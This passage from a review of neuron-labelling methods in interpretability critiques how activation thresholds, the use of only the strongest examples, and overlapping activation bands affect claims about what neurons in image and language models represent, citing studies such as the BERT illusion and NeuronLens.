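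Some results are much less sensitive to the threshold. The labelling method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) keeps only images on which the neuron's activation is high relative to its median. Changing the required ratio from 4 to 12 kept one similarity score for ResNet-50's labels between 0.78 and 0.80. But all of these settings select from the strongest activations, so the test doesn't cover weaker ones.

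*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) varies a threshold over a wider span, although it selects neurons rather than activation values. For each task, it takes the neurons that contribute most to the model's output, then measures the overlap between different tasks' selections, again by IoU. With the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks from the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks from different domains. With the top 5%, the ratio is 1.4. The difference stays statistically significant throughout, but its size depends on the cut-off. The paper attributes the decline to less specialised neurons entering the selection. Chance overlap also grows, from an expected IoU of 0.00025 for two random selections of 0.05% to 0.026 for two of 5%.

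### The number and boundaries of clusters

La Rosa and colleagues compared five, ten and fifteen clusters on 50 random neurons. With more clusters, scores fell slightly and many labels appeared more than once. Fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

The lower scores are a poor reason to prefer five clusters, since narrower ranges have lower chance scores. If a range holding 34% of positions is split into two equal halves, the IoU of an unrelated label that covers 54% of positions drops from 0.26 to 0.15 with no change in the neuron. The repeated labels are a better reason, but if a quarter of the labels are new, some concepts may show up only in the finer division. The lift of these new labels would show whether they are real matches or more default labels.

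Suppose a concept covers 1% of positions and exactly matches an activation range of 1%, for an IoU of 1. If a fixed percentile boundary cuts this range in half, each half has an IoU of only 0.5. La Rosa and colleagues wanted to avoid this loss, but k-means uses only the activation values, so its boundaries can also cut a concept in two. Percentile ranges have the advantage that they can all be the same size, which gives a label the same ceiling and chance score in each.

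La Rosa and colleagues do not report comparing k-means with percentiles. They acknowledge that their labels depend heavily on the ranges the clustering finds, and suggest comparing other clustering algorithms or designing one for this purpose.

### When the search misses the best formula

A range can also seem to lack a concept because beam search missed the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin measured how often this happens.

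Their algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that each partial formula could reach with further concepts added. It discards every formula whose highest possible score is below the best guaranteed score found so far, extends the most promising of the rest, and continues until none are left. They prove that the result is the best formula of the permitted length, provided formulas use each concept once and grow by one concept at a time, and the operators never include a position where all the concepts are absent. On Broden, it took about 96 minutes per neuron for ResNet18, much the same as ordinary beam search, while beam searches guided by estimates took about two minutes.

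The optimality is a mathematical result, but the share of formulas that beam search gets wrong is a measurement, and it varies between networks. With Broden's overlapping concepts and the top 0.5% of activations, the figures were:

| Network | Formulas that differ from the optimum | Average IoU of these: beam search | Average IoU of these: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
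| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Some of the beam search formulas that differ from the optimal ones have exactly the same IoU and combine the same concepts in another way. In DenseNet161, this is true of 27% of the differing formulas. For the rest, about 28% of all neurons in the network, beam search missed a higher score.

The improvements are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they change the verdict on a neuron only if its IoU was already just below the cut-off. This could happen fairly often in DenseNet161, where the average IoU of the affected neurons rises past 0.04. In one example, the label *(table OR sink) AND white*, with an IoU of 0.036, became *(white AND table) OR sink*, with 0.040. For most neurons in the other two networks, a better search would change the wording of the label but not whether the neuron counts as having one.

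A label's wording can still mislead. Beam search labeled one neuron *(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room*, which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no such examples, so it provides no evidence for this. The optimal search returned *(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit*, with the same IoU.

La Rosa and Gilpin also tested the highest of the five clusters in DenseNet161, which is wider than the top 0.5%, and found that over 30% of the beam-search formulas were not optimal. Neither test covers the ranges near zero, where default labels are most common. A missed formula there would need an IoU above the default label's score of about 0.27. The ceiling on IoU rules this out for any label smaller than about a quarter of the range.

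### Concept Induction and its 80% rule

The same difficulties arise in a method that doesn't use IoU. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) labels neurons by Concept Induction, a form of logical reasoning that looks for a description fitting one set of examples and not another. The paper studies a layer of 64 neurons in a ResNet50V2 network trained to recognise ten types of scene. Each neuron has one activation per image.

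1. For each neuron, they find its maximum activation over 1,370 images. Images with at least 80% of this maximum are positive examples, and those with at most 20% are negative examples.
2. A program searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for the label that best separates the two sets, based on the objects annotated in each image.
3. They search Google Images for the label and run most of the results through the network. If at least 80% of these target images activate the neuron, the label counts as confirmed.

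The first step leaves out every image whose activation is between 20% and 80% of the maximum, so activations in that range don't affect the label. The third step doesn't measure how often the neuron responds to anything else. Dalal and colleagues confirmed 19 distinct labels using an 80% cut-off that they call "somewhat arbitrary".

The verdict also depends on what counts as activating the neuron. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, requires at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, but its reported activations are inconsistent with that threshold. The neuron labeled *cross walk* has a maximum of 10.90, which puts the threshold at 8.72, and 91% of target images in a follow-up test supposedly reached it. But the average activation across the target images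 was 4.17, which is impossible if 91% of them reached 8.72. The later error-margin paper gives the same percentages for the confirmation images as the share with any activation above zero. The method therefore derives its labels from the strongest activations and confirms them on activations of any strength. With the 80% threshold, *cross walk* would have failed the follow-up test, since at least half of the target images had activations of 4.13 or less.

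The share of other images that activate the neuron is a better guide to how specific it is. Dividing the target rate by this non-target rate gives a ratio close to lift when the concept is rare:

| Label | Target images that activate the neuron | Non-target images that activate it | Ratio | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *central reservation* | 95.5% | 85.0% | 1.1 | yes |
| *skyscraper, river* | 77.7% | 35.5% | 2.2 | no |
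| *cross walk* | 88.7% | 28.9% | 3.1 | yes |
| *open fireplace, coffee table* | 88.5% | 16.4% | 5.4 | yes |

The neuron for *central reservation* (the strip between the two sides of a road) is active on 85% of non-target images, so an average collection of unrelated images would pass the 80% test. The rule fails here, as an IoU cut-off of 0.04 does in a wide range, because it doesn't account for what chance alone would produce. *Skyscraper, river* misses the 80% threshold by 2.3 percentage points, although its neuron distinguishes target images from others much better.

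### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how the share of non-target images that activate a neuron changes with the activation threshold. For the neuron labeled *buffet*, 32.7% of non-target images from Google produced an activation above zero. Raising the threshold to a fifth of the neuron's maximum reduced the share to 12.4%. It was 3.7% at two fifths and 0.8% at three fifths.

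A falling non-target rate alone doesn't show that the neuron becomes more specific as its activation rises, because any neuron, even one that responds at random, responds to fewer images at a higher threshold. Showing this would require comparing the target and non-target rates at the same thresholds. Dalal and colleagues give the target rate only for activations above zero, where it is 83.6%, or 2.6 times the non-target rate. We don't know whether that ratio rises or falls at higher thresholds.

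They call the non-target rate an error margin and take it to mean that at most 12.4% of *buffet* detections would be wrong. But the 12.4% is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron, whereas the error rate is the share of activating images that have no buffet. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet and all of them activate the neuron. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 images would activate it too, so 92% of the detections would be wrong. The error rate would be as low as 12.4% only if nearly half of all images showed a buffet.

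The margins also depend on the images. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on ADE20K, using extra annotations from human raters. Non-target rates were generally lower than on Google's images, but those for *buffet* rose to 40.1%, 25.8%, 9.5% and 1.8%. At the second threshold, their figures exceed the original margin for five of 33 labels, including *buffet* and *cross walk*.

Requiring several neurons to be active together also reduces non-target activations. One neuron labeled *skyscraper* is active on 99% of target images and 55% of others, a ratio of 1.8. Four neurons that respond to skyscrapers are all active on 81% of target images and 13% of others, a ratio of 6.2. So the same layer can appear to distinguish skyscrapers poorly or fairly well, depending on whether the method uses one neuron or several.

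*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) applied the method to another network, InceptionV3, trained on scenes from SUN2012. It confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and for 29 of these the activations on target images were also significantly stronger. Non-target rates ranged from 23% for *crosswalk* to 78% for *fence*. *Crosswalk* passed the 80% rule by little more than one percentage point, but its target rate was 3.5 times its non-target rate, while *fence* passed with 98.75% and a ratio of only 1.3.

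The other 32 neurons may still have a concept. The program returns a ranked list of labels, and a lower-ranked one might have passed. A label can also fail because of the Google images. In the original study, Dalal and colleagues show crosswalk pictures that failed to activate the *cross walk* neuron, and most of these were computer-generated, unlike the photographs the network had learned from.

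## What is missed by looking only at the strongest activations

Most of the methods described so far label a neuron using only its strongest activations. This can be misleading, because researchers' tests suggest that the strongest examples are a poor guide to the rest of the range, and that the rest of the range has more than a minor effect on the network's output.

### The BERT illusion

BERT is a language model from Google that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number in the final layer's list as a neuron and looked for patterns in the sentences that gave each neuron its highest values. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages collected for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online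 novels.

The Quora sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 are about what a song means. The top sentences from the question-answering passages open with a date and report an event, such as plans for a stadium or a wartime air battle. In the top sentences from the novels, characters take things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

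To find out how common this is, annotators read sets of ten sentences, with two annotators judging each set. They didn't know whether a set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random mixture of the 768 numbers) or ten sentences picked at random.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
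| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

A neuron's top ten sentences usually had something in common, but the pattern often changed with the dataset. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top ten sentences isn't evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

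The sample is small. The paper reports 25 neurons, but that is the sum of its counts for the four datasets, so a neuron seems to be counted once for each dataset it was tested on. The average of 2.5 patterns would then come from fewer than 25 distinct neurons.

### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. Each covers a narrow slice of English, and a simple linear classifier can usually tell from the 768 numbers which dataset a sentence came from. They also compared the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of datasets, and found that the ranges overlap in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one dataset are higher than all ten from the other. If two such datasets were pooled, the new top ten would contain only sentences from the dataset with the higher activations, and the other dataset's pattern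 would lie further down the range. For many neurons, the changing patterns may partly reflect different activation ranges.

Differences between datasets explain why the patterns change, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute their existence to the way BERT groups sentences. BERT gives sentences on similar topics similar lists of numbers, so if one sentence has an extreme value for a neuron, its closest neighbours are likely to have high values too. The top ten sentences can then share a topic even if the neuron doesn't track that topic anywhere else.

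They tested this by comparing the similarities among a neuron's top ten sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the dataset. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so grouping may account for only some of the patterns.

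In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences that differ most from the others also fill 48% of all top-ten places. These unusual sentences are not the main cause of the illusion, however, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them, and even when they removed the most unusual 10%.

The last cause is annotator error. People tend to see patterns even in random sentences, as the 14% figure shows, and some see them more readily than others. Of the six annotators, the most cautious found 0.56 patterns per set and the least cautious found 1.6.

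BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets, about four times the share expected if the datasets were independent. Common words such as *can* and *is* were among those that most often showed a steady trend.

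The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can easily hide which concepts it tracks. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share one that the neuron doesn't track. A neuron may also track several concepts. In an example from the paper, a direction combines ten concepts and each of its top ten sentences expresses a different one, so a reader would see no pattern.

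### People predicting activations from extreme images

With images, researchers can test directly whether the strongest examples help people predict other activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports such a test on 767 units from nine image networks. Crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

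In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and had to pick which of two new images activates it more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. In the easy version, all the images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. The strongly activating examples and test images were among the unit's top 200 out of about a million. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time.

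Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with captions. They kept the examples the same but used less extreme test images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and declined further at the lower percentiles. When the examples were instead synthetic images, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, accuracy was close to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes often became hard to predict in the harder versions.

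An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do, and even the hardest version of the experiment used images from near the top of the range. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the middle of the range, where prediction is probably even harder.

The drop may occur because the unit responds to something else at lower activations, in which case the examples are misleading. Or the unit may respond to the same concept throughout, but the concept is harder to recognise when it is small, partly hidden or present to some degree in both test images.

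Zimmermann and colleagues consider whether the harder task would be unfair because a unit might have a separate group of very high activations for one concept. Examples from that group would not help with the others. They found no such group. The distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so they expect the unit to behave in much the same way on the less extreme images.

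A single smooth peak in a neuron's activations is weak evidence for a single concept, because two overlapping groups of activations can also form one. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Someone who had seen only its top images would have no reason to think it responds to dogs.

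### OpenAI's scores on top and random text

The scores from OpenAI's 2023 project, in which GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons, also depend on which activations the test includes. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models exist, but the choice of test text still matters.

GPT-4 received only excerpts from the extreme top of each neuron's activation range. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, these were the top five of 60,000 excerpts, each 64 tokens long, an even narrower selection than Atkinson and Feucht describe. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes that OpenAI tried adding examples with lower activations, which reduced the scores.

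*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions of the scoring test, in which a second model predicts activations from the description. The random-only version used five random excerpts, and the top-and-random version used five random excerpts and five of those that activated the neuron most strongly.

Scores were low on random text and somewhat higher when the test included top excerpts. Even then, Atkinson and Feucht report an average correlation of only 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. The average over all neurons was about 0.15.

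OpenAI also used a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones. The score is 1 if the network's output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. Oikarinen and Weng report that most descriptions scored very close to 0 on random text. These scores aren't comparable with the correlations, but they suggest that a description based on the strongest activations gave the second model almost no information about the neuron's effect on ordinary text.

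Lee and colleagues later rescored some of the neurons, using GPT-3.5 to make the predictions. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations using OpenAI's original prompt, random neurons averaged 0.12, and neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 averaged 0.23. The weaker predictor may explain some of the second group's decline, but some decline is also expected because those neurons were selected for their high scores, which are partly luck.

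A good description can score low on random text. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Five excerpts have only 320 tokens, and a neuron that responds to a rare word will probably be inactive on all of them. Adding top excerpts solves this problem, but the test then tends to reward descriptions that are too broad.

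A description with a high score can also be poor at predicting when the neuron activates. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that the description covers most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took 300 descriptions with at least this score and tested how well they predict which inputs produce any activation above zero. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.56. So even for these neurons, which are among the best explained in GPT-2, many inputs fit the description without activating the neuron, or activated it without fitting the description.

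A good score also doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder latents can get surprisingly similar scores whether the underlying language model is trained or has random weights. This resembles the result for random directions in BERT.

For image networks, Oikarinen and Weng measured how well labels predict activations across the whole range, using 10,000 ImageNet images that were not used to choose the labels. In a late layer of ResNet-50, predictions from Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the real activations. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Their method, which fits a weighted sum of several concepts to the whole range, reached 0.38.

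### Top Impact

The weaker activations could still be unimportant if the network's output hardly depended on them. To test this, Oikarinen and Weng removed ResNet-50's neurons one at a time and measured how much of each neuron's effect came from the images that activate it most.

1. They run an image through the network twice, once normally and once with the neuron's activation replaced by zero.
2. They record the change in accuracy, which is whether a right answer becomes wrong or the reverse, and the change in loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer a lower probability.
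3. They divide each change by the network's total accuracy or loss over all the images. The average of the two, with signs chosen so that a helpful neuron gets a positive value, is the neuron's impact on that image.
4. They rank the images by the neuron's average activation and add up the impacts, ignoring their signs.

Top Impact is the share of the total that comes from a given fraction β of images at the top of the ranking:

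TI(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top β of images) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, the top 0.2% of images had 1.5% of the total impact, the top 10% had 31%, and the top half had 77%. Subtracting these cumulative figures from one another gives the impact of each part of the range:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total impact | Impact per image (average = 1) |
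|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.2–2% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 2–10% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 10–50% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.45 |

An image in the top 0.2% of activations has about 17 times the impact of one in the bottom half. But the bottom half has 250 times as many images, so its total impact is about 15 times as large. Some labelling methods use only the strongest activations. CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 images, which are the top 0.2%, and MILAN uses the top 15, which have 0.26% of the impact.

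Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a neuron's impact is distributed "quite evenly across all inputs". This describes the network's first layer well, since the top 10% of images there have 12% of the impact. It's less true of the last group of layers, where the top 10% have 39% and the bottom half has only 15%. Researchers who label neurons have mostly looked for objects and other complex concepts in late layers, where the strongest activations are more informative than the overall averages suggest.

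### What counts as impact

Top Impact measures how much the output changes, not how much useful information the neuron provides. Because the sum ignores signs, a change that makes the prediction worse counts as much as one that makes it better. If a neuron's weak activations were pure noise that raised the output on some images and lowered it on others, they would still add to its total impact. A large share of the total impact therefore doesn't show that weak activations represent a concept.

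The choice of zero as the replacement also matters. If a neuron is nearly always active, later layers have adjusted to its usual level during training. Setting it to zero gives them an input they rarely or never receive, so part of the impact comes from the unfamiliar input.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 14 on one image in ten and 10 on the other nine, and the output changes in proportion to the change in activation. Replacing the activation with zero changes the activation by 14 on the strong image and by a total of 90 on the other nine, so the top 10% of images account for 13% of the impact on the output. Replacing it with its average, 10.4, changes the activation by 3.6 on the strong image and by a total of 3.6 on the other nine, so the top 10% account for half the impact, even though the neuron is the same.

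Oikarinen and Weng replace activations with their average when they calculate ablation scores, but with zero when they calculate Top Impact. Repeating the Top Impact measurement with averages would show how much of the weaker images' share depends on the use of zero. The difference would probably be largest for neurons that are active on nearly every image.

The 1.5% figure also doesn't apply directly to Network Dissection, because Top Impact ranks whole images, while Network Dissection selects positions within them. With images of the usual size, the last layer of ResNet-50 has 49 positions per image, so the top 0.5% of positions could lie in as many as a quarter of all images. An image with a moderate average activation may contain one of these positions, and much of the image's impact may come from that position. Network Dissection's top 0.5% could therefore account for considerably more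 than 1.5% of a neuron's total impact.

### Masking one activation range at a time

La Rosa and colleagues' masking test addresses this question more directly because it removes activation values in a chosen range rather than whole images. They separately masked each of the five ranges from Clustered Compositional Explanations and the top 0.5% of activations, and counted how often the network's prediction changed in each case.

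| Activations masked | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions. The figures support this, even for the lowest range, where nearly all the labels are default labels. A range can therefore affect the output even if the search finds no specific concept in it.

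The ranges are not equally important despite the similar percentages, because the masks remove very different numbers of activations. If its labels did no better than chance, the lowest range would hold 34% of all positions. Masking it would then remove 68 times as many activations as masking the top 0.5%, yet it changes fewer predictions. Individual weak activations therefore have far less effect than individual strong ones, partly because they are already close to zero and masking changes each one only slightly.

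Masking the top 0.5% of activations changes 12.9% of predictions, and masking the whole highest range, which includes them, changes 13.8%. The rest of that range seems to have little effect once the strongest activations are masked. This is consistent with labelling methods' focus on the top 0.5%, at least within the highest range, but ranges 2 to 4 have nearly as much effect as the top 0.5%.

The percentages may also be so close because some images are near ties. The network gives two scenes almost the same probability for these images, so almost any disturbance could change its answer. If about a tenth of the images are near ties, every mask might change the predictions for mostly the same images, regardless of what it removes. Comparing which images' predictions changed under each mask would show whether this happens.

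Masking can also create activation maps that the network would not normally produce. Weaker activations often surround stronger ones, so masking a middle range leaves peaks with a ring of zeros around them. Some predictions may change because of this unusual pattern rather than because information was lost. A useful control would mask randomly chosen activations that match each range in number and total size. If masking a range changed more predictions than masking its control, that would be better evidence that the network uses the information in that range.

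## Neurons that respond to different concepts at different strengths

Even if the network uses a neuron's weaker activations, they may lack a good label because the neuron is polysemantic. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, activates strongly for skiing and more weakly for dogs. Labelling each range separately helps only if the concepts produce activations of different strengths.

### Separated and overlapping bands

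A concept's band is the range of activations it produces in a neuron. If dogs produce activations between 2 and 3, and cars produce activations between 6 and 7, the bands don't overlap, so an activation of 6.4 indicates a car. A method that labels each range separately can then find both concepts.

If dogs and cars both produce activations between 2 and 7, an activation of 6.4 could come from either, and no choice of bounds will separate them. The formula *dog OR car* would still fit, but formulas work only when there are few concepts. Suppose a range holds 30% of all positions and consists of 30 objects that cover 1% each. The best formula of three objects has an IoU of 0.10, whereas three unrelated colours that cover 60% of positions score 0.25. The search therefore returns the colours, a default label, even though the range consists entirely of named concepts. Lift would identify the objects,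 since each occurs 3.3 times as often in the range as in the dataset.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. But both kinds of band can be measured without knowing what causes the polysemanticity.

### Two counts of polysemantic neurons

Mu and Andreas examined the top 0.5% of activations for each of 128 neurons and judged 31% of the neurons polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues examined all five activation ranges of 128 neurons and judged about 85% polysemantic. They counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels of all its ranges were related. For example, one polysemantic neuron has labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

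This rule raises the count even if no range is more mixed than the top one. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of neurons would have at least one such range. The close match with 85% is partly a coincidence, because ranges of the same neuron are not independent, which lowers the expected figure, and the rule also requires labels to be related across ranges, which raises it. The formulas also contained up to ten concepts in the earlier count and up to three in the later one.

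Default labels make the 85% harder to interpret. In ResNet18, 93% of the lowest ranges had a default label. If the inspectors had treated default labels such as *Black OR Blue OR Grey* as unrelated to the labels of higher ranges, only about 7% of neurons could have passed. About 15% did, so the inspectors must have overlooked some default labels or accepted them as related.

La Rosa and colleagues warn that their count is subjective and only an indication. The same is true of the 31%, which depends on whether the inspector looks at images or only at words. Mu and Andreas judged 88 neurons meaningful, but 28 of these, such as the detector of vertical rails, had formulas whose concepts were not obviously related. An inspector who saw only the formulas would probably have called these 28 polysemantic too, raising the total to 53%.

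### NeuronLens

NeuronLens replaces this kind of judgement with measurement. It starts from a concept and looks for that concept's activation range in each neuron. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) applied it to the language models BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Each neuron in their study is a single number in a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

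Their main concepts are the classes in labelled text datasets. AG-News has four classes of news story (world, sports, business, and science and technology), Emotions has six emotions, and DBPedia-14 has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry. IMDB and SST2 each divide film reviews into positive and negative. The smaller models had extra training on these classification tasks, while Llama had only a few examples in its prompt.

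1. They run labelled texts through the model and record one activation per neuron for each text, at the position the model uses to predict the class.
2. For a given concept, they rank the neurons by average absolute activation on its texts. They keep the top 50% in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama.
3. For each of these neurons, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations on the concept's texts. The concept's range runs from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, with τ = 2.5. If the activations are normally distributed, it holds 98.76% of them.
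4. To erase the concept, they set each of these neurons to zero whenever its activation falls in the range. For comparison, they set the same neurons to zero at all times.

Successful erasure would make the model fail on the target concept and leave the others intact. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and texts | Target: whole neurons | Target: ranges | Others: whole neurons | Others: ranges |
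|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT, Emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT, DBPedia | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
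| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Both masks reduce accuracy on the target concept by about the same amount, because the range contains nearly all of the target's activations and the masks are therefore almost identical on its texts. The masks should therefore be compared mainly on the other concepts, where range masking leaves activations unchanged only if they fall outside the target's range.

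BERT's results are weak evidence here, because BERT retains its other concepts even when whole neurons are set to zero. In GPT-2, zeroing only a range of each neuron's activations clearly does less damage to accuracy than zeroing the whole neuron. The effect on confidence is less clear. On AG-News, the average probability that GPT-2 gave to the right answer for other classes fell by 22 points with ranges and 16 with whole neurons. In Llama, the damage is smaller with ranges but still severe, at 48 to 66 points. If each class had its own band in these neurons, erasing one class should have barely affected the others.

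Part of this damage comes from setting activations to zero. Haider and colleagues also tried a gentler change that sets an activation at μ to zero but lets one near the edge of the range keep up to half its value. With this change, Llama lost 69 points on the target class and 19 on the others, averaged over DBPedia's 14 classes. The damage to other classes therefore doesn't directly measure overlap.

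Little damage to other classes doesn't prove that concepts occupy separate activation ranges either. Haider and colleagues varied τ, which sets the width of the range, for GPT-2 on AG-News. As the range widened from 0.3σ to 2.4σ on either side of the mean, accuracy on the target class fell from 90% to 61%, while accuracy on other classes fell only from 94.5% to 93.1%. At 4.5σ, the range probably includes most of the other classes' activations as well, yet accuracy on those classes was still 88%. GPT-2 seems to stay accurate on them even after losing most of the activations in these neurons.

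Range masking reduced Llama's ability to predict ordinary text less than setting whole neurons to zero did. Its perplexity on Wikipedia, where higher means worse prediction, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range masking and to about 12 with whole neurons set to zero. Some of this advantage may be unrelated to concepts, because the ranges come from positions where the model is about to name a class, and activations elsewhere in a text may lie outside them.

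The best evidence for separated bands comes from narrower concepts (pronouns, closing punctuation, opening brackets and verb forms). Haider and colleagues used 400 Wikipedia samples per concept to set the ranges and another 100 to test them. When they erased one of these concepts from Llama using activation ranges, the change in accuracy on its alternatives varied from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 18. Erasing whole neurons instead lowered accuracy by 10 to 59 points. For this test, the researchers chose the neurons whose average activations differ most between concepts, so the result shows only that some neurons have fairly separate bands.

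### How much the bands overlap

Haider and colleagues describe a neuron's activations for different concepts as bell-shaped distributions with "limited overlap". How far apart must two of these distributions be for an activation range to identify one concept?

Suppose a neuron's activations for two concepts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and means *d* standard deviations apart. The area shared by the two curves is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. If μ is the first concept's mean, the range μ ± τσ also contains a share Φ(τ − *d*) − Φ(−τ − *d*) of the second concept's activations.

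| Distance between means | Area shared by the curves | Second concept inside μ ± 2σ of the first | Inside μ ± 2.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 62% | 84% | 93% |
| 2σ | 32% | 50% | 69% |
| 3σ | 13% | 16% | 31% |
| 4σ | 5% | 2% | 7% |

When the means of two concepts are only 1σ apart, the target's range of μ ± 2.5σ is nearly useless as a label. Suppose a dataset has four equally common classes, and the means of the other three all lie 1σ from the target's. The range then has a detection accuracy of 0.99, but its activation coverage is only 0.26, barely above the target's base rate of 0.25. The means must be about 2.5σ apart for the range to exclude half of the second concept's activations, and about 4σ apart for it to exclude over 90%.

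Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of concepts using AUROC, the probability that a random activation for one concept exceeds a random activation for the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means that neither concept tends to produce higher activations, and 1 means that the two never overlap. They report the results as percentages of overlap:

| Model | Texts | Pairs with less than 25% overlap | Pairs with more than 75% overlap |
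|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama | DBPedia | 27% | 24% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama | AG-News | 18% | 28% |

"Limited overlap" fairly describes BERT on DBPedia but not Llama on Emotions, where about three quarters of pairs overlap by more than half. Haider and colleagues list as a limitation that the distributions still partly overlap, so ranges can't fully separate a neuron's concepts.

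Even the pairs with the least overlap may be hard to tell apart, because most of one concept's activations can fall in the other's range. The paper doesn't give a formula for converting an AUROC to a percentage overlap, but a natural choice is 2 × (1 − AUROC), which gives 100% overlap at an AUROC of 0.5 and 0% at 1. An overlap of 25% would then mean an AUROC of 0.875. For normal distributions, this puts the means 1.6σ apart, and the first concept's range would hold 81% of the second's activations. If the 25% is instead the area shared by the two curves, the means are 2.3σ apart and the range holds 58%.

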